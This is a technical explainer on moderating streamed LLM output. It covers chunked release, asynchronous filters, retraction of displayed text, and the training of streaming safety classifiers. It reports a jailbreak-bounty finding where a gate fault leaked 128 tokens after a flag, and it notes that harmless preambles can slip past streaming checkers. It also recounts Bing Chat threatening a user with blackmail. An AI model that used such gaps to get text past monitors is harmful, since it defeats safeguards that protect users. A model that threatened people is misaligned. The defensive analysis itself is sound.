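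NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports a test of 20 requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Turning on streaming cut the average wait for the first token from 3.68 seconds to 0.55. The test used NeMo's default setting, which shows text before checking it, so the 0.55 seconds exclude the time to fill and check a 200-token chunk. A developer who holds chunks for checking should expect a longer wait.

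### Checking one chunk while the model writes the next

The simplest program stops the model after each chunk, waits for the verdict and then lets the model continue. With n chunks, this adds n × d to the total time. In the running example, eight checks would add 0.8 seconds. If the chunks were 10 tokens long, 40 checks would add 4 seconds to an answer that takes 8 seconds to write.

SentGuard avoids most of this delay by letting the model write the next chunk into the waiting buffer during the check. Yu and colleagues compared the two designs in a simulation that replayed answers from their test set. Answers averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and checks averaged 36 milliseconds each. They assumed that no check flagged anything, so the results show the delay for harmless answers.

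Pausing for every check added 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds at all writing speeds. With overlapped checks, the added time depends on how long the model takes to write a chunk:

added total time = (n − 1) × max(0, d − c / v) + d

The final d is the time it takes to check the last chunk. The model has finished writing by then, so this check can't overlap with writing. For every other chunk, the formula includes only any time the check takes beyond the time needed to write the next chunk.

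At 160 tokens a second, the model takes 62.5 milliseconds to write a 10-token chunk. Each check takes 36 milliseconds, so it ends before the next chunk is full, and only the final check adds to the total time. Checking therefore adds 36 milliseconds at 160 tokens a second and at every slower speed that Yu and colleagues simulated.

At 320 tokens a second, the model writes a chunk in 31.25 milliseconds. Each check now takes 4.75 milliseconds longer than that, so the checker falls further behind with every chunk. The formula gives a delay of 15 × 4.75 + 36, or about 107 milliseconds. Yu and colleagues report 102.5, which is what the formula gives with 14 late checks instead of 15. With either figure, overlapping removes more than four fifths of the delay that pausing would cause.

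For each chunk after the first, overlapping checking with writing saves the checking time or the writing time, whichever is shorter. In this example, the saving is 36 milliseconds per chunk until the model writes 10-token chunks faster than they can be checked, which happens at 10 / 0.036, or about 278 tokens a second. Above that speed, the saving equals the writing time, which shrinks as the model speeds up. An extremely fast model would finish writing almost at once and leave the checker with 16 checks to do, so the added time would approach the 576 milliseconds of the design that pauses.

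The table compares the added time with the time to first visible text at four speeds, again leaving out the time to first token. The added times for 20 and 160 tokens a second match Yu and colleagues' results. The other values come from the formulas, and 640 tokens a second is faster than any speed Yu and colleagues simulated.

| Writing speed | Added total time, pausing | Added total time, overlapped | First visible text, chunks | First visible text, whole answer held |
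|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens a second | 576 ms | 36 ms | 0.54 seconds | 8.04 seconds |
| 160 tokens a second | 576 ms | 36 ms | 0.10 seconds | 1.04 seconds |
| 320 tokens a second | 576 ms | 107 ms | 0.07 seconds | 0.54 seconds |
| 640 tokens a second | 576 ms | 342 ms | 0.05 seconds | 0.29 seconds |

The 36 milliseconds is the added delay at the end of the answer. Overlapping can't shorten the wait for the first chunk, because the model has to complete it and the checker has to pass it before the user sees any text. At 20 tokens a second, that takes 0.54 seconds, while plain streaming would show the first token after 0.05 seconds.

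Real delays will vary more than these averages suggest. At 160 tokens a second, the model writes about six tokens during one check. If the next chunk is only "Yes," the model finishes it before the checker is free, so the chunk has to wait. The checker can catch up when a longer chunk follows. A busy checker is a more serious problem because each check can take longer. If each check took 72 milliseconds instead of 36, the added time at 160 tokens a second would rise from 36 to about 215 milliseconds.

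### When the checker can't keep up

If one checker handles one chunk at a time, checking a chunk must take no longer than writing it. The shortest chunk that meets this condition has v × d tokens. In the running example, that is 50 × 0.1 = 5 tokens, and the first words would appear after 0.2 seconds, twice the checking time.

Making the chunks even shorter would make the full answer take longer. With 2-token chunks, the model would fill each one in 0.04 seconds, but the checker would have to run 200 checks of 0.1 seconds each. The first two tokens would appear after 0.14 seconds and the last two after about 20 seconds, instead of 8.1.

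*Predict, Don't React* expresses the same limit as the time for one check divided by the model's time per token. If this ratio is below 1, the checker can judge every token before the next one arrives. For chunks, the ratio has to stay below the number of tokens in a chunk. The ratio is 5 in the running example, well below a chunk length of 50. For SentGuard at 320 tokens a second, it is 11.5, slightly above the average chunk length of 10.

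A slow checker doesn't have to stop the model, because the buffer can store the unchecked text. After the first release, text appears at about the checker's speed instead of the model's. SentGuard checks 278 tokens a second, or about 12,500 words a minute. No reader would notice the slower speed, but someone waiting to copy a long piece of code might.

Running checks in parallel also reduces the delay. A developer may want separate checks for harmful content, personal information and false claims. If each takes 0.1 seconds, running them one after another delays every chunk by 0.3 seconds, while running them together delays it by 0.1. NeMo has a setting for this. AWS suggests going further, with several buffers and guardrails that each apply a different policy, although its sample program doesn't include this. Running checks in parallel doesn't reduce the amount of computing the provider has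 to pay for.

### Harm spread across chunks

The checker can pass a chunk that looks harmless until later text shows how it can be used. Suppose a model writes an email in which a bank asks customers to confirm their details. The first 300 tokens look like an ordinary business template, and the checker passes them. Around token 340, the answer explains how to link the email to a copy of the bank's website and collect the passwords. The checker flags that chunk and the server withholds it, but the user already has the email.

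The chunk length determines how much of the email the user receives. With 50-token chunks, the server releases 300 tokens before it reaches the flagged chunk. With 200-token chunks, it releases 200, and if it holds the whole answer, it releases none.

Sometimes stopping late is enough. If one chunk of an answer gives a street address and a later chunk names the private person who lives there, withholding the name prevents most of the harm. The email is different because a fraudster can use its early part without the later explanation.

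Rereading more of the answer helps the checker notice such cases but can't take back chunks already released. With a 50-token overlap, the checker may read the passage about passwords without most of the email, and it might not recognize the fraud. A checker that rereads the whole answer is more likely to recognize it, but in either case most of the email is already on the screen. Yu and colleagues' SentGuard rereads everything and flagged 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences on average, but they acknowledge that released text "cannot be withdrawn from the user" and that the buffer does not eliminate exposure.

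For some simple rules, chunked release can be as strict as a buffered system. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) describes a mechanism that behaves exactly like a specified buffered system, but only for a narrow text policy that the developer declares in advance. It can't recognize paraphrases or account for context the way a trained checker can. It would not help with the fraudulent email, whose early sentences break no rule about wording.

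When harm depends on meaning, a system can ensure that users see no part of a flagged answer only by holding the whole answer until it is checked.

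## Showing text at once and checking it afterwards

Releasing text in checked chunks still makes every user wait (1.1 seconds in the running example, with 50-token chunks). Checking text after displaying it removes the wait, but if the checker flags something, the user has already received at least part of it.

### Two copies of every token

The procedure resembles chunked release, but nothing waits for the verdict:

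1. The model writes a token. The server sends it to the user's app and adds a copy to the text that the checker will read.
2. When enough new text has accumulated, the server starts a check. The model keeps writing and the server keeps sending.
3. If the text passes, the user notices nothing, and the server collects text for the next check.
4. If the checker flags the text, the server stops the stream and tells the app why.
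5. The app either leaves the text on the screen or removes it.

If the server shows text before checking it, an overloaded checker lets more flagged text reach users. The developer may not notice, because the chatbot seems as fast as ever, whereas holding text until it passes would make users wait longer and complain. If the checker crashes when text is shown first, the whole answer gets through unless the developer has programmed the stream to stop.

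### How much flagged text gets out

Exposure runs from the first offending token to the last token the server sends before it stops. Suppose the checker runs every k tokens and takes d seconds per check, while the model writes v tokens a second. The offending passage starts somewhere within an interval, and the check can't begin until that interval is full. Let a be the number of tokens from the first offending one to the end of the interval, which is between 1 and k. The model then writes another v × d tokens during the check:

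exposure = a + v × d

The worst case is k + v × d, or 55 tokens (about 41 words) in the running example with a check every 50 tokens. The average is about 30 tokens if the passage is equally likely to start anywhere in the interval between checks.

The formula assumes that the checker flags the passage the first time it reads any of it. That is optimistic if the passage starts at token 49, because the first check then includes only two of its tokens. If the checker needs m further checks before it flags the text, the exposure becomes

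exposure = a + m × k + v × d

If it takes one more check to catch the passage that starts at token 49, the exposure is 2 + 50 + 5 = 57 tokens. In the worst case, the extra check raises the exposure from 55 tokens to 105. How often an extra check is needed depends on how well the checker judges unfinished text.

When the server shows text before checking it, a faster model lets users see more unchecked text, although it shortens their wait when the server holds chunks. During a 0.1-second check, a model that writes 20 tokens a second adds 2 tokens, and one that writes 320 adds 32. If the check took a second, the faster model would add 320, most of a typical answer.

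Checking more often reduces the exposure, up to a point. In the running example, a check every 10 tokens lowers the worst case to 15 tokens. But a checker that handles one check at a time can't start the next until it has finished the last, and the model writes 5 tokens in the meantime. Even if the checker starts again as soon as it is free, the worst case is 2 × v × d = 10 tokens, or seven or eight words. Reducing the exposure further requires a faster checker or several running in parallel.

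### Azure's asynchronous filter

On Azure OpenAI, developers can replace the default buffered mode with the Asynchronous Filter. The server then buffers nothing, so filtering doesn't delay the text. However, Microsoft guarantees only that a filtering signal will arrive within about 1,000 characters of the text that breaks the policy.

At four characters per token, 1,000 characters is about 250 tokens, which the model in the running example writes in 5 seconds. (Assuming six characters per word gives 222 tokens.) The 300-word answer has only about 1,800 characters, so if the offending passage starts after token 150, the model could finish the answer before the signal is due.

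The app receives the text and the verdicts in separate messages. Text messages carry new tokens and no verdict. Annotation messages carry no text, only a verdict on text that the server has already sent. Three fields tell the app which text a verdict covers:

- `start_offset` and `end_offset` are the character positions where the judged text begins and ends.
- `check_offset` is the position up to which the filters have completely finished. It never decreases.

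Microsoft counts the positions from the start of the prompt, not the start of the answer. In one of its examples, the user asks "What is color?", which is 14 characters long, but the first verdict on the answer starts at character 44. The count apparently includes some formatting that the user didn't type, so an app that subtracts only the length of the question would remove the wrong text.

In Microsoft's other example, a user asks for the lyrics of a well-known song, and the model starts to write them out. Two verdicts then arrive for the same text, from character 65 to character 1,056. The first rates it safe in four categories: hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The second flags it as protected material, and the stream ends. By then, the server has sent all 991 characters, or about 165 words.

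In both messages `check_offset` is still 65, so the filters had not finished checking any of the answer when the "safe" verdict arrived. An app therefore can't treat the first verdict as clearance and has to wait until `check_offset` moves past the text in question.

An app can also close the connection too early. In the example about color, the last verdict arrives after the message that marks the end of the model's answer. An app that disconnects at that message never receives the verdict on the final part of the text.

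Microsoft suggests the asynchronous mode for internal development tools and creative writing assistants. Microsoft's copyright commitment to its customers may not cover text that the filter flags late.

### Bedrock, NeMo and OpenAI's Guardrails

Bedrock's asynchronous mode works similarly. The server sends each piece of the answer as soon as it is available, scans it in the background, and blocks later pieces once the scan finds a problem. AWS gives no equivalent of Microsoft's 1,000-character limit in its description of the mode, so a developer would have to measure how much problematic text users could see before the block.

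The asynchronous mode can't mask sensitive information. If a developer switched a customer service bot to this mode for speed, the bot would no longer mask account numbers.

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails has a setting called `stream_first` that controls whether users see text before it is checked. When it is on, the server sends tokens to the user while collecting copies, and checks the copies when they fill a chunk. With the default chunk of 200 tokens, the user in the running example sees at most 205 unchecked tokens, or about 154 words. NVIDIA recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context and 128 for lower delay. With `stream_first` on, chunk length doesn't affect when the text appears, but shorter chunks reduce how much unchecked text the user can see, to at most 133 tokens for chunks of 128.

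If a check fails, NeMo inserts an error object into the stream. NVIDIA warns that the user may already have received the objectionable text and leaves the developer's program to handle that. The same article states that checking chunk by chunk keeps partial answers from exposing unsafe content. This is true only when `stream_first` is off, and the article's sample configuration turns it on.

OpenAI's Guardrails library also shows text first when streaming is on. OpenAI recommends this setting for low-risk applications where speed matters.

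| System | Shows text first by default when streaming? | Worst-case exposure in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI | No | About 250 tokens |
| Bedrock | No | No figure given |
| NeMo Guardrails | Yes | About 205 tokens |
| OpenAI Guardrails | Yes | No figure given |

The defaults matter because a developer who turns on streaming for speed may not realize that users will now see text before it is checked. With NeMo and OpenAI's library, turning on streaming is enough to show unchecked text, while on Azure and Bedrock the developer has to choose that separately.

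### Taking text back

Once the server has sent text, only the app can remove it from the screen. The company that supplies the checker usually doesn't write the app, so each developer has to write their own code to remove text. Microsoft strongly recommends that apps act on its checker's results, for example by redacting flagged text.

Ordinary methods of displaying streamed text don't remove anything. Chrome for Developers' *Best practices to render streamed LLM responses* (2025) advises web developers to add each new piece to the page without changing the existing text, because rebuilding the page for every piece is inefficient. Its sample program also scans the text for malicious code and, if it finds any, stops adding text but leaves the earlier text in place. To retract an answer, a developer has to write extra code that finds the flagged passage, deletes it and explains to the user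 what happened.

The extra code is worth writing because people read much more slowly than models write. Suppose the offending passage starts at token 200 of the running example, and the checker runs every 50 tokens. The stream stops within about 5 seconds, when someone reading steadily from the top has read about 27 tokens and won't reach the passage for another half a minute. This reader never sees the passage if the app removes it at once, but will read it later if the stream merely stops and the text stays on the screen.

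By the same arithmetic, a steady reader would see the start of the passage before it was removed only if the passage began within about the first six tokens. For someone skimming at four times the normal speed, the limit is about 23 tokens. These figures don't apply to people who watch the newest line as it appears, and they can't be relied on when someone is trying to get the text.

By the time a check finds a problem in an answer, the user may have copied the text or recorded the screen, and a screen reader may have read part of it aloud. The app may also have saved the text in its logs or shown it in a notification. Many chat apps send the earlier conversation back to the model with each new request, so if such an app deletes the text only from the screen, the model will receive it again on the next turn.

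In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) measured how much retracted text reaches users' devices. In March 2025, they asked five Chinese chatbots 80 politically sensitive questions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, five times each. They decrypted the traffic to their own browser and compared the text that arrived with the text on the page. The filters enforced government censorship, but retraction works the same way for any other policy.

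All five services sent part or all of the answer to the browser before blocking it. For DeepSeek and Qwen, the blocked answers were on average nearly as long as complete ones. In one case, Qwen's server sent a complete answer when asked who leads China, but the page displayed only a warning about inappropriate content. Baidu's chatbot sent whole answers but hid most of the text on the page, sometimes all but a word or two. When a service searched the web before blocking an answer, the browser had already received the list of search results.

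Such long leaks suggest that the filters either ran infrequently or recognized the forbidden material late. The filters also blocked answers inconsistently. For 349 questions, they blocked at least one of five answers, but they blocked all five for only 29 of those questions. Blocks on the question itself were far more consistent, probably because the question stays the same while the model words each answer differently.

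### Answers that vanished in front of users

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to a limited group of users in early February 2023. Within days, some of them saw it delete its own messages. Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, received a message threatening blackmail, hacking and exposure. The message then disappeared and, according to an archived press report in the AI Incident Database, was replaced by a stock apology that suggested learning more about the topic on bing.com.

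The retraction didn't keep the threat from the public, because Lazar had recorded the screen and posted the video on Twitter. TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* quoted the deleted message from the video. The chatbot also deleted messages it had shown to Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist who asked about its "shadow self". According to BigDATAwire (2023), a message about hacking banks and nuclear plants vanished soon after it appeared, and the chatbot deleted another later in the conversation. Roose's account of the deleted messages also reached the press.

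Microsoft later replaced Bing Chat with Copilot, which kept the behavior for at least some time. 404 Media's *Microsoft’s AI Will Delete Its Own Answers Before Your Eyes* describes a Reddit user who asked what the slang word "gyatt" means. Copilot correctly explained that it expresses excitement, often about someone's buttocks, but then stopped mid-sentence, deleted the explanation and suggested a different topic. There seems to be no published test of whether Copilot still does this in late 2026.

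The check probably flagged the slang answer by mistake, and retraction makes such mistakes more noticeable because the user sees a useful answer disappear. If the server had held the answer back, the user would have seen only a refusal and might have assumed that Copilot didn't know the word.

In January 2025, many more people saw this happen in DeepSeek's app, which had become the most downloaded in Apple's App Store. Meyer (2025), in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, reported that both the app and the website started writing about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, then replaced the text with "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope." When asked about the Uyghur minority, they wrote several paragraphs before showing the same message.

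Many users described the deletions on social media, and Futurism reported on a Reddit user's screen recording of an answer about the "Tank Man" photograph as it vanished. The deletion showed that the model could write about the subject and that something else in the system had intervened, which a refusal from the start would not have revealed. Meyer found further evidence by running a much smaller DeepSeek model on a laptop, where it answered questions about both subjects, though the comparison is suggestive at best because that was a different model.

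DeepSeek still retracts answers. *The answers that disappear* (AIthropology Lab, 2026) describes a test on 17 November 2026 in which testers asked it in Spanish whether Chinese platforms delete feminist posts. The screen showed the model's reasoning as it worked. It had found 29 search results, opened five pages and begun to summarize them, including an official campaign against "extreme feminism". The testers saved this text a few seconds after sending the question. When they looked again, a one-line refusal had replaced it. They tried six questions on nine models that night, and in two cases text appeared and then disappeared.

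These accounts come from journalists, testers and people who chose to post about what they saw, so they don't show how a typical user reacts. They are enough to establish that retracting text is a poor way to keep it secret, because a single recording preserves it. Retraction may still be useful for sparing ordinary readers something unpleasant.

### 128 tokens past the stop

The exposure formula assumes that the server stops sending as soon as the verdict arrives. A fault in this step, the gate, can let text through even when the checker works correctly.

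Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found such a fault while testing a new set of checkers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a checker that scores the answer at every token and stops the stream when the score passes a threshold. The company invited 405 people to attack a model guarded by this system and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that reliably gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a field. Participants had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics.

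One report at first appeared successful, but the researchers found that the checker had flagged the harmful text. An implementation error had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens, which is about 96 words, or 2.6 seconds of writing in the running example. An attacker who gets that much extra text on every attempt can build up a longer answer by repeatedly asking for the next part.

A stricter checker would not have fixed this. The tested version was already so strict that it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. Apart from the faulty case, none of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. Sharma and colleagues concluded that developers need to test the deployment system as well as the classifier.

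The usual accuracy test can't detect this kind of fault. It runs the checker on a set of harmful and harmless answers and counts how many it judges correctly, so every answer that leaked 128 tokens would count as a success because the checker flagged it. To find the leak, testers have to measure what reaches the user's device.

A developer can do this with harmless text by replacing the checker with a stand-in that always flags the answer at token 100. In the running example, the model writes 5 more tokens during the 0.1 seconds the stand-in takes, so about 105 tokens should arrive. If 233 arrive, the gate has the same fault as Anthropic's. The developer can then see whether the app removes the text from both the screen and the conversation history. A second stand-in that never returns a result would show whether the stream stops when the checker fails or continues to the end.

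## How a checker judges an unfinished answer

Chunked release and check after display both need a checker that can judge an answer before the model finishes it. An answer that opens with "To get into a locked house, you first need to" might become a burglar's guide or advice about calling a locksmith. A checker will stop many harmless answers if it flags such openings, but will let some harmful answers continue if it waits for more text. Several research groups have therefore trained streaming classifiers to score incomplete answers.

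### Whole-answer checkers on partial text

Most checkers learn from complete answers, each with a single label. Li and colleagues trained one this way on top of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model. It wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless answers when it checked each answer once, in full, and 36.8% when it rechecked the text after every new token. Rechecking also raised the share of harmful answers it caught from 92.3% to 98.4%.

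Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*. They trained five checkers on complete answers from seven open models, then gave them only the first part of each test answer. They scored the checkers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a checker ranks harmful answers above harmless ones across all thresholds. After 30% of the answer, the checkers reached about 85% to 95% of their full-answer score. Llama Guard, the best of them, scored 0.05 from the request alone, about 0.78 after 30% of the answer and 0.885 at the end.

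The two results are compatible. Mishra and colleagues' checkers judged each partial answer once, while Li and colleagues' checker could make a new mistake at every token. Mishra and colleagues did not run a system that stops answers, so their scores leave out the false alarms that build up over many checks.

Their result also depends on how answers usually begin. "I can't help with that" and "Sure, here is how" show within a few words whether the model is refusing or complying. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could ask the model to start with a harmless preamble. According to *FreoStream* (2026), because streaming checkers lack the later text, they block sensitive but harmless answers and do worse against jailbreaks.

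### Predicting the label of the full answer

One remedy is to train the checker on beginnings as well as on complete answers. This requires a target, the score that the checker should have given at each point. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers use the label of the full answer as the target everywhere. Sharma and colleagues added a small layer to a language model that turns its internal state at each token into a score between 0 and 1. The model stores its earlier calculations, so it reads each token once instead of rereading the whole answer. The training loss is

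loss = λ × L_next + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

BCE(y, p) = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

Here y is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and pₜ is the checker's score after t tokens. BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is large when the score is near 0 for a harmful answer or near 1 for a harmless one. L_next is the usual loss for predicting the next token. The researchers kept it, with weight λ, to regularize the training.

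Harmful and harmless answers often start alike. The checker learns what share of the training answers with a given beginning end up harmful. If half of the training answers beginning "The process starts with" are harmful, the loss for that opening is lowest at a score of 0.5, even though the four words are innocent. A training set needs plenty of harmful examples, so the share of harmful answers is usually much higher there than in real traffic, and the checker can score ordinary openings too high.

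A second problem is that a stopped stream stays stopped. If the scores for three successive tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 and the threshold is 0.6, the answer ends at the second token, and the lower third score makes no difference. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the checker on its highest score so far, the cumulative maximum:

pₜ = max(s₁, …, sₜ)

where sₜ is the raw score at token t. In a harmless answer, a single spike now raises the loss at every later position, which teaches the checker to avoid spikes. But each correction reaches only the token with the highest score, and this can make training unstable. The researchers solved this by changing gradually from one score to the other:

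pₜ = (1 − ω) × sₜ + ω × max(s₁, …, sₜ)

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three quarters of the way through training.

### Marking where the harm begins

The training data can also show which part of an answer is harmful, so that the checker doesn't learn to distrust the innocent opening. These labels are hard to obtain. Li and colleagues built FineHarm, a set of 29,000 answers with a label for every word. A language model first labeled each sentence. Within the harmful sentences, the researchers then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful, but not function words such as prepositions. This method is crude, since it marks "kitchen" as harmful if the word appears in a sentence about making a weapon there. The researchers had tried two more sophisticated methods, but found that they produced worse labels.

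They used the data to train the Streaming Content Monitor, which has a loss with three parts:

loss = α × L_token + (1 − α) × L_answer + β × L_logic

L_token compares the checker's scores with the word labels, and L_answer compares its verdict on the full answer with the answer's label. L_logic ties the two together:

L_logic = −log(1 − c_answer + c_answer × c_token)

where c_answer is the checker's score for the full answer and c_token is the highest score of any token in it. If c_answer is 0.9 and no token scores above 0.1, L_logic is 1.66. If one token scores 0.9, it falls to 0.09. The checker thus pays a penalty for calling an answer harmful without finding any harmful words. Without this part, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers fell from 97.9 to 92.5 in a version with 1.5 billion parameters.

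The monitor stops an answer once it has flagged k tokens in total. Raising k increased the share of stopped answers that were harmful from about 84% to 98%, but lowered the share of harmful answers caught from 99% to 91%. The count never resets, so a long harmless answer has more chances to reach k than a short one.

The 7-billion-parameter version caught 97.2% of harmful answers and flagged 2.3% of harmless ones, compared with 36.8% for the whole-answer checker of the same size. These figures probably overstate its accuracy, because the test answers came from the same dataset as the training answers.

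Qwen3Guard-Stream, from the developers of the Qwen models, uses a simpler kind of label. Its training data mark the first token at which the answer becomes unsafe, and everything after it also counts as unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) adds a third label to "safe" and "unsafe": "controversial", for text that one policy would allow and another would forbid. Developers can treat such text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

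Exact boundaries take a lot of work to find, and a boundary given as a token number fits only models with the same tokenizer. Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026) avoids some of this work by labeling segments of an answer. It trains the checker only at positions near the end of each segment, where there is enough text to justify the label.

### Forecasting from sampled continuations

The actual ending of a training answer is only one of the ways it could have continued. StreamGuard, the checker introduced in *Predict, Don't React*, learns from several. Its target after t tokens is the expected harmfulness of the finished answer:

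V(x, y₁ … yₜ) = E[ J(x, y₁ … yₜ + continuation) ]

Here x is the request, and J is a judge that scores a complete answer from 0 to 1. The expectation covers all plausible continuations, which is far too many to compute, so the researchers sampled M of them and averaged the scores:

v̂ₜ = (1 / M) × Σ J(x, y₁ … yₜ + sampled continuation)

StreamGuard's training data uses four continuations from each of four open models, so M = 16, with a whole-answer version of Qwen3Guard as the judge. If the judge gives 12 continuations a score of 1 and the other four a score of 0, the target is 0.75. At the last token, the target is the answer's own label. Only the training data requires this sampling. In use, StreamGuard reads the text so far and outputs its estimate directly.

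Anthropic's target is in effect the same forecast, based only on the continuation in the training data. Using sixteen continuations makes the target less noisy. The word "The" at the start of a harmful answer immediately gets a low target if most of the sampled continuations are harmless.

A forecast can also stop an answer earlier than a boundary label would. If the text leads up to instructions for a bomb but does not yet contain any, a boundary checker may still pass it, while StreamGuard gives it a high score. But a forecast may also stop an answer that would have stayed harmless.

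How often this happens depends on which models write the continuations. When all the continuations came from Llama 3 8B, the resulting checker stopped 93.8% of unsafe answers in time, compared with 85.9% when they came from Qwen2.5 7B. Either checker's forecasts might be too pessimistic for a developer whose model often switches to a refusal halfway through an answer.

How the 16 scores are combined also affects the results. Using the highest score instead of the mean raised timely stops from 92.6% to 95.1%, but raised false alarms from 4.5% to 6.8% on XSTest, a set that includes harmless answers with alarming words. Using the lowest score reduced false alarms only slightly, to 4.1%, but reduced timely stops to 82.5%.

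Checkers are still somewhat less accurate when they judge unfinished text. Across six test sets, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had an average F1 of 83.6 in its whole-answer version and 80.4 in its streaming version. StreamGuard had 81.9.

### Many checks and one false alarm

A streaming checker can ruin a harmless answer by wrongly flagging a single token, even if it judges all the others correctly. Researchers score these systems accordingly. *NExT-Guard* (2026), for example, counts an answer as unsafe if the checker triggers at any time.

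Suppose that each check of a harmless answer has a probability a of raising a false alarm, independently of the others. The probability that K checks raise at least one is

1 − (1 − a)ᴷ

The table uses a = 0.1%, or one mistake in a thousand checks.

| Checks per answer | Example | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whole answer | 0.1% |
| 8 | 400 tokens, every 50 tokens | 0.8% |
| 16 | 160 tokens, every 10 tokens | 1.6% |
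| 160 | 160 tokens, every token | 15% |
| 400 | 400 tokens, every token | 33% |

To keep the total at 1% with 400 checks, the developer would need a checker that errs only once in about 40,000 checks.

The table is only an illustration, because a checker's real errors are correlated. The text after 201 tokens is nearly the same as the text after 200, so a checker that passes one will usually pass the other. If the errors were perfectly correlated, 400 checks would flag no more harmless answers than a single check would.

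Li and colleagues' whole-answer checker falls between these extremes. The harmless answers in their dataset average roughly 290 tokens. At an error rate of 6.7% per check, independent errors would produce about 19 flags in an answer of that length. The researchers never required more than 10 flags to stop an answer, so independent errors would have stopped nearly all the harmless answers, but the checker stopped 36.8% of them.

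Yu and colleagues found a similar problem with checking after every sentence. On StreamSafe, the test set they built for SentGuard, the whole-answer version of Qwen3Guard had a high F1 of 95.3 on complete answers. When it checked the same kind of text sentence by sentence, it flagged 45.4% of the harmless answers at least once.

Requiring more than one flag is a simple way to reduce such errors. Qwen3Guard-Stream and StreamGuard count an answer as unsafe only after two unsafe verdicts in a row. If errors were independent, this would cut the chance of a false alarm over 400 checks from 33% to about 0.04%. The real improvement is smaller because a mistaken flag on one token makes a mistaken flag on the next more likely.

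### Averaging out the spikes

Anthropic's newer checkers address false alarms in training. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the researchers trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the language model's internal activations at each token. The result is a score zₜ that is positive if the probe rates the answer as more likely harmful than not. During training, they averaged the scores of the latest 16 tokens:

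z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose 15 tokens score −3, one scores +20, and the threshold for stopping the answer is 0. Without averaging, the single high score would stop the answer. The average is about −1.6, so the answer continues.

Averaging also delays the stop when an answer really is harmful. If the scores jump from −3 to +3 when the harmful part begins, the average becomes positive only at the ninth harmful token. At 50 tokens a second, the delay is less than a fifth of a second. For convenience, the deployed probe uses an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight and requires the system to store only one number.

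The second change is in the loss, which gives each position its own weight:

loss = Σₜ wₜ × BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ))

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σᵤ exp(z̄ᵤ)

The function σ converts a score into a probability, and the weights add up to 1. (The general formula divides the scores by a temperature, which the researchers set to 1.)

The weights keep the penalty small when the probe gives low scores to the opening of a harmful answer, before any harm has appeared. If the average score in a harmful answer is −4 at an early position and +4 at a later one, the later position has about 3,000 times the weight of the earlier one, so rating the opening as harmless adds almost nothing to the loss. In a harmless answer, a spike to +4 gets the same large weight, but there it is an error that would wrongly stop the stream, and it adds a lot to the loss.

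Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set the threshold of each version so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. With both changes, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. Either change alone helped, but using both worked best.

*PGuard* similarly keeps several running averages that fade at different speeds. The fast-fading ones respond to the latest words, while the slow-fading ones retain evidence from earlier in the answer. To save work, the checker can update the averages at every token but report a score only every few tokens.

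### Whether the stop comes in time

Even a checker that flags every harmful answer can be too slow if the user has already read the dangerous part. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 10,000 outputs from jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons. Their system, which checks both the request and the answer, blocked 96.70% of them. For the attempts that only the answer checker had blocked, they cut the text at the token where the checker's score first passed the threshold. They had a language model compare each shortened text with an unguarded model's reply to the same question. That model classified 117 of the shortened texts as harmful, or 1.17% of all attempts.

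The answer checker was late in more than 1.17% of its own stops, because the 10,000 attempts behind that figure include those that the system blocked at the request, before any answer could leak. Sharma and colleagues don't say how many attempts it blocked that way, so the exact share is unknown.

Another 330 attempts got past the system entirely. If all those outputs were harmful, late stops made up about a quarter of the failures. The count also relies on one language model's judgment and assumes that the stream ends exactly at the flagged token. The 128-token fault in the same company's earlier test shows that this is not guaranteed.

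The 2026 paper uses an easier standard. Cunningham and colleagues graded the harmfulness of the complete answer but counted an attack as stopped if the checker flagged it at any point, even on the last sentence of a complete set of instructions. They note that this may underestimate how many attacks succeed, so the 1.4% for their probe is not comparable with the earlier 1.17%.

StreamGuard's test uses 813 unsafe answers from a Qwen test set in which annotations mark the first unsafe sentence. The test counts a stop as on time if it comes by the end of that sentence.

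| Checker (8 billion parameters) | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |

For both checkers, misses are more common than late stops, so an unsafe answer that gets past the first unsafe sentence will probably run to the end. Even when a stop counts as "on time", the user may have already received nearly all of that sentence. According to *Predict, Don't React*, the first unsafe sentence was the first sentence of the answer in 91% of cases, so the test mostly measures how fast a checker recognizes answers that are unsafe from the start. It contains few answers like the fraudulent email, where the harm shows only after hundreds of tokens.

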